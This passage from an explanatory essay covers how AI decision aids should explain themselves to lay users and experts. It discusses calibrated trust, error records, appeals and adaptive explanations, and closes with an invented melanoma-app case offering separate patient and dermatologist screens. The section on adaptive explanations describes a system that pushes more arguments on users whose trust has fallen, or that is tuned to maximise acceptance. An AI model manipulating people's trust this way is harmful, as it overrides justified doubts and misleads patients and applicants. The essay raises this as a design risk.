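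Users can't reliably judge a system's accuracy from a few outcomes. If a system is right 79% of the time, about one user in seven will see it get at least four of their first ten cases wrong. A published record of thousands of cases is a better guide, if the cases resemble the user's own and the record includes the system's misses. A record based only on biopsy results would leave out melanomas that the system called harmless and nobody removed. Lenders' records have a similar gap, because lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

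Doctors also seem to trust AI advice less when some of it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows across their two experiments. Doctors rated the AI-labelled advice 4.96 out of 7 in the first experiment, where two of the eight diagnoses were wrong, and 5.28 in the second, where all were correct. Ratings of human-labelled advice hardly differed. The experiments involved different doctors and took place two years apart, so the errors may not be the only cause.

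Stated limits give people another reason to trust a system in some cases and not in others. The chatbot that stated an explanation's limits improved understanding, but its designers did not measure whether it made trust more accurate. Unlike stated limits, an appeal to a human can correct the result as well as reassure the person. An appeal like Nadia's is worth little if staff always confirm the score, so a lender should publish how often appeals succeed. None of these experiments compared an appeal with an explanation.

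A complete record and a reviewer with real authority give a lay person who can't check a heat map better grounds for trust than the map does. A dermatologist also needs the record.

### Explanations that adapt to the user

An adaptive system changes its explanations according to its estimate of the user's skill, trust or recent behaviour. Asking people about their skill is easy but unreliable, as it was in the restaurant game described earlier. A short test measures skill better but takes time. A system can also record how often someone accepts its advice, but this doesn't distinguish an expert who agrees with correct advice from a novice who accepts everything. Cau and Spano suggest measuring how well people's confidence matches their accuracy before they start using the AI.

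The system in *Adjust for Trust* normally shows a prediction and a confidence score. When a user reports trust of 4 or lower out of 10, it adds an explanation supporting its recommendation. The paper reports that adapting to trust reduced inappropriate reliance. The steered chat from He and colleagues instead adapted to the features people had named as important to their first decision. It did not reliably improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary preset chat.

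A rule that works in one setting may not work in another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the most effective kind of support depended on the task. Raees and Papangelis report that studies often don't relate people's skills to measures of reliance, which leaves designers with little evidence about which explanations to show to whom.

If experts were rare, even a good test of expertise would label many lay people as experts. Suppose 10 of every 100 people who use a skin app are clinicians, and a quiz classifies 90% of clinicians and 90% of lay people correctly. It would label nine clinicians and nine lay people as experts, so half of the people shown the explanation meant for experts would be lay people.

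Adapting an explanation to its reader can also mean withholding information. If an applicant's answers suggest that numbers confuse her, a lender's system might leave out the figures she needs to spot an error. A safer design would keep the same facts available to everyone and change only what appears first.

The most serious objection is that adaptation can become manipulation. A patient's trust may fall because the system has just made a mistake. If the system then gives her more arguments for its next answer, it may overcome doubts that are justified. A company could also tune the rule to maximise acceptance, since acceptance is easy to measure and the right diagnosis is often not known until much later. Showing counterarguments when trust is high would make the rule less one-sided, but users should still know that the system adapts to their trust and be able to turn this off.

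### One mole, two screens

In this invented example, Leila photographs a mole on her calf with her clinic's app, and the AI system classifies it as a probable melanoma with a score of 72%. The clinic has checked that the scores are calibrated and that the outlines faithfully show what affected the result. Leila and her dermatologist see different screens.

**Leila's screen**

| What she sees | Why it is there | What nobody has tested |
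|---|---|---|
| "A dermatologist needs to examine this mole. Your appointment is on Thursday." | Lay people asked about consequences, and she can't judge the diagnosis herself | Whether putting this first makes patients more likely to attend |
| "Of every 100 moles with this result, about 72 are melanomas." | People follow confidence labels, which helps when the labels match the AI's accuracy | This wording, and its effect on anxiety |
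| Her photograph with the ragged border outlined, and a sentence saying what the outline means | Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users understood pictures better with text | Whether this holds for images of moles |
| "The outline doesn't prove that this is cancer, and one photograph can't show whether the mole has changed." | Xuan and colleagues improved understanding by stating limits | Its effect on medical decisions |
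| "Has it changed?", with space to answer | Patients often leave out important symptoms | Whether her answer improves the diagnosis |
| Common questions with answers written by the clinic | He and colleagues' free chat led people to give up right answers | Whether patients would find this enough |
| The name and number of a nurse who can bring the appointment forward | Lay people asked who was responsible | Whether it makes trust better founded |

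Her screen leaves out persuasive text about the diagnosis because such text made lay people follow wrong verdicts more closely. If the AI had called the mole harmless, the first line should still tell her to see a doctor about any changes, because false reassurance could do more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

**The dermatologist's screen**

| What she sees | Why it is there | What remains uncertain |
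|---|---|---|
| The photograph and a box for her own diagnosis, before the AI's | Answering first may reduce deference | Whether it improves her final diagnosis |
| The melanoma characteristics the AI found, each outlined | Chanda and colleagues found a gain of 2.8 points | How much of the gain came from seeing the images twice |
| Signs that the mole is harmless | Arguments on both sides made students accept fewer wrong answers | Whether this helps dermatologists |
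| No ranked list of five diagnoses | Radiologists often followed a wrong first diagnosis from such a list | Whether the list itself or the particular errors misled them |
| Leila's note that the mole has doubled in size since spring, marked "not used by the AI" | Clinical history made radiologists more accurate | Whether the label helps doctors weigh the AI's advice |
| The system's record at this clinic, including melanomas it missed | Outcomes affected reliance more than explanations did in Ahn and colleagues' experiments | Whether doctors use a summary record well |
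| Later, the biopsy result beside her diagnosis and the AI's | It lets her learn from both sets of mistakes | Whether she would overreact to single cases |

A family doctor might need a version between these two. The arrows on X-rays suggest that doctors without specialist training benefit from being shown where to look, but a family doctor might also need definitions of the characteristics that a dermatologist recognises at once.

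Leila should be able to open the dermatologist's screen too. She may not understand all of it, but she could notice that the dermatologist's copy of her note has the wrong date, or show the screen to another doctor for a second opinion.
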